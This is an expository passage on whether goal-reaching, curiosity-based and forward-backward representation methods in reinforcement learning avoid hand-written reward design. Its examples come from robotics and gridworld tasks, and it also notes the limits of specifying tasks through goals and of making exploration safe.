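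*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with reward design. It compares a version of PPO that calculates advantages from a contrastive score with ordinary PPO trained on each environment's hand-written dense reward. The contrastive version did at least as well on 12 of 18 tasks. It did well when agents chose from a fixed list of actions but fell behind when actions were continuous, as they are for most robots.

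The difference grew with difficulty on Connector, in which a team of agents must connect points on a grid. Both methods succeeded about 91% of the time with 3 agents. With 23 agents on a larger grid, the contrastive version succeeded 10.7% of the time and the dense reward 0.6%.

The researchers also tried seven plausible rewards and seven plausible goals on each of two tasks. Results varied far more between the rewards than between the goals. This is evidence that the exact choice of goal matters less than the exact choice of reward, although the size of the difference depends on which rewards and goals they chose. Success in these tasks also means reaching a recognisable situation, which suits a method that pursues goals.

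### Curiosity bonuses

Curiosity methods reward an agent for unfamiliar experiences instead of a goal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network $h$ whose random weights never change, and train a second network $\hat h$ to predict its output. The bonus is the prediction error,

$$b(s) = \lVert \hat h(s) - h(s) \rVert^2$$

which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the agent sees similar ones. Added to the game's score, this bonus let an agent beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations, and the agent occasionally completed the first level.

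The bonus helps the agent find a first success but does not identify which action led to it. Suppose the corridor also contains a useless pebble, and the agent receives a simpler bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$th encounter with an object. On its hundredth encounter with either object, the agent receives 0.1 for picking it up, although only the key opens the door. As both bonuses fade, the agent still has to trace the door's reward back through 20 coin flips.

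Curiosity-driven exploration can also fail when there are too many possibilities to explore. Park and colleagues report that random network distillation and another curiosity method did not produce a single eight-cube tower in a billion steps. Cubes can lie on a table in an enormous number of unfamiliar arrangements, and a novelty bonus does not specifically reward those that resemble a tower.

### Learning before the reward arrives

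A third approach learns the consequences of actions first and accepts any reward later. It builds on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a given policy, this records how often the agent can expect to visit each state after an action, with later visits discounted:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, P(s_{t+k+1} = s' \mid s_t = s, a_t = a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

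Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a house has two rooms. Turning left leads to 7 discounted visits to the kitchen and 3 to the hall, while turning right leads to 2 and 8. If the designer later sets a reward of 1 for being in the kitchen, the values of turning left and right are 7 and 2. If the reward is for being in the hall instead, they are 3 and 8. The agent can calculate either pair without new experience. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) points out that the discounted visit count for a single state is, up to a constant factor, the goal-reaching value that contrastive methods estimate.

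However, $M^\pi$ describes only one policy, and a new reward usually calls for a new one. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) solves this with a **forward-backward representation**, which covers a whole family of policies $\pi_z$. Each policy has a list of numbers $z$ as its command. Two networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate the visits under every policy in the family:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

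where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data. Training also makes $\pi_z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. When a reward $r$ arrives, the program averages over stored states to get the command

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

Substituting the approximation into the formula for $Q$ gives $Q^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. The policy with command $z_r$ already picks the action that maximises this quantity. If the approximation is exact, the policy takes the best action according to its own action values, so it is optimal for $r$. In practice, $F$ and $B$ have a limited number of dimensions, so they blur some differences between states. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler version that learns $F$ and $B$ only for the policy that produced the data, then derives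 the other policies.

### One controller for many humanoid tasks

These methods worked in simple environments but struggled with complicated bodies. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that unguided exploration is unlikely to produce useful data for an unstable humanoid, which mostly falls over. Its method keeps the policies close to recordings of movement, using a classifier much like GAIL's. The recordings need no rewards or task labels. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the resulting model, Motivo, can follow complex motions, reach poses and maximise combined rewards without further training.

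*BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach by combining reward-free practice in a simulator with motion-capture data. Its controller can also adapt to a new task with a little extra experience. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the ground, so the policy determines how to carry out a command on the terrain in front of the robot.

The range of tasks is strong evidence that one round of training can replace many separate ones. It is weaker evidence that a robot can learn without human guidance, because the recordings provide the guidance on useful movement that used to come from rewards for posture and foot placement.

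### Do these methods avoid reward design?

Goal-reaching methods do much of what a hand-written reward would do for exploration and credit assignment, but someone still has to define the task by choosing a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined goals by the object's position alone, and counted a push as successful if the object was within 7 centimetres of the goal and a slide if it was within 20. Eysenbach and colleagues used only the horizontal position as the goal in the Ant maze.

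Success doesn't depend on anything the goal leaves out. If the goal in the corridor records only the agent's position, an agent without the key succeeds by standing at the closed door, and it learns nothing about keys from relabelling. Including everything in the goal adds irrelevant requirements. For example, a photograph of a tidy room also specifies where the robot's arm should be.

Some preferences are about how an agent reaches a goal, and the final state does not show whether they were met. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching a goal in 18 steps is worth 0.835, compared with 0.818 for 20 steps. A goal-reaching agent therefore prefers the faster route even if it uses twice the energy or narrowly misses a person. The designer could add an energy meter to the state and set the goal of arriving with 50 joules used, but that goal would not specify how much extra time the agent should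 take to save a joule.

A goal leaves much of an agent's behavior unspecified. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, humanoids controlled by four-layer networks fell or threw themselves at the target. With 256 layers, one learned to vault over the wall of a U-shaped maze. A designer who wanted the robot to walk round the wall would have to specify that as well.

One reply is that the designer can add such preferences after pretraining. Forward-backward representations make this easy, because the command is an average of rewards. If $r = r_{\text{task}} - c\,r_{\text{energy}}$, then

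$$z_r = z_{\text{task}} - c\, z_{\text{energy}}$$

so trying a different penalty $c$ takes one subtraction instead of a new training run. The reward can also be simple, because the representation already accounts for delayed consequences.

This makes reward design less work, but the designer still has to write the right reward. An exact forward-backward representation would find the best policy for a badly written reward too, so P25's reward in Hungry Thirsty would still produce an agent that drinks forever. The reward also can depend only on what $B$ receives as input. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) notes that $B$ in a pretrained controller for the G1 humanoid receives only the state of the robot's own body. A designer therefore cannot express a reward for moving a cube or opening a door, or a penalty for pressing too hard, since the inputs do not include contact forces.

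To make single-goal agents avoid one room in a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues set the representation of every state in that room to $-\psi(g)$, the negative of the goal's representation. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found another way to the goal. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The method discourages the agent from entering the room but does not guarantee that it will stay out, and a person still has to decide which room to avoid.

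Adding a constraint after pretraining also doesn't make the pretraining itself safe. While learning to put the lid on the box, the arm that Liu and colleagues trained went through a stage of punching the lid to flip it over. This was harmless in a simulator, but a real robot exploring the same way could damage itself or its surroundings before anyone added a penalty.
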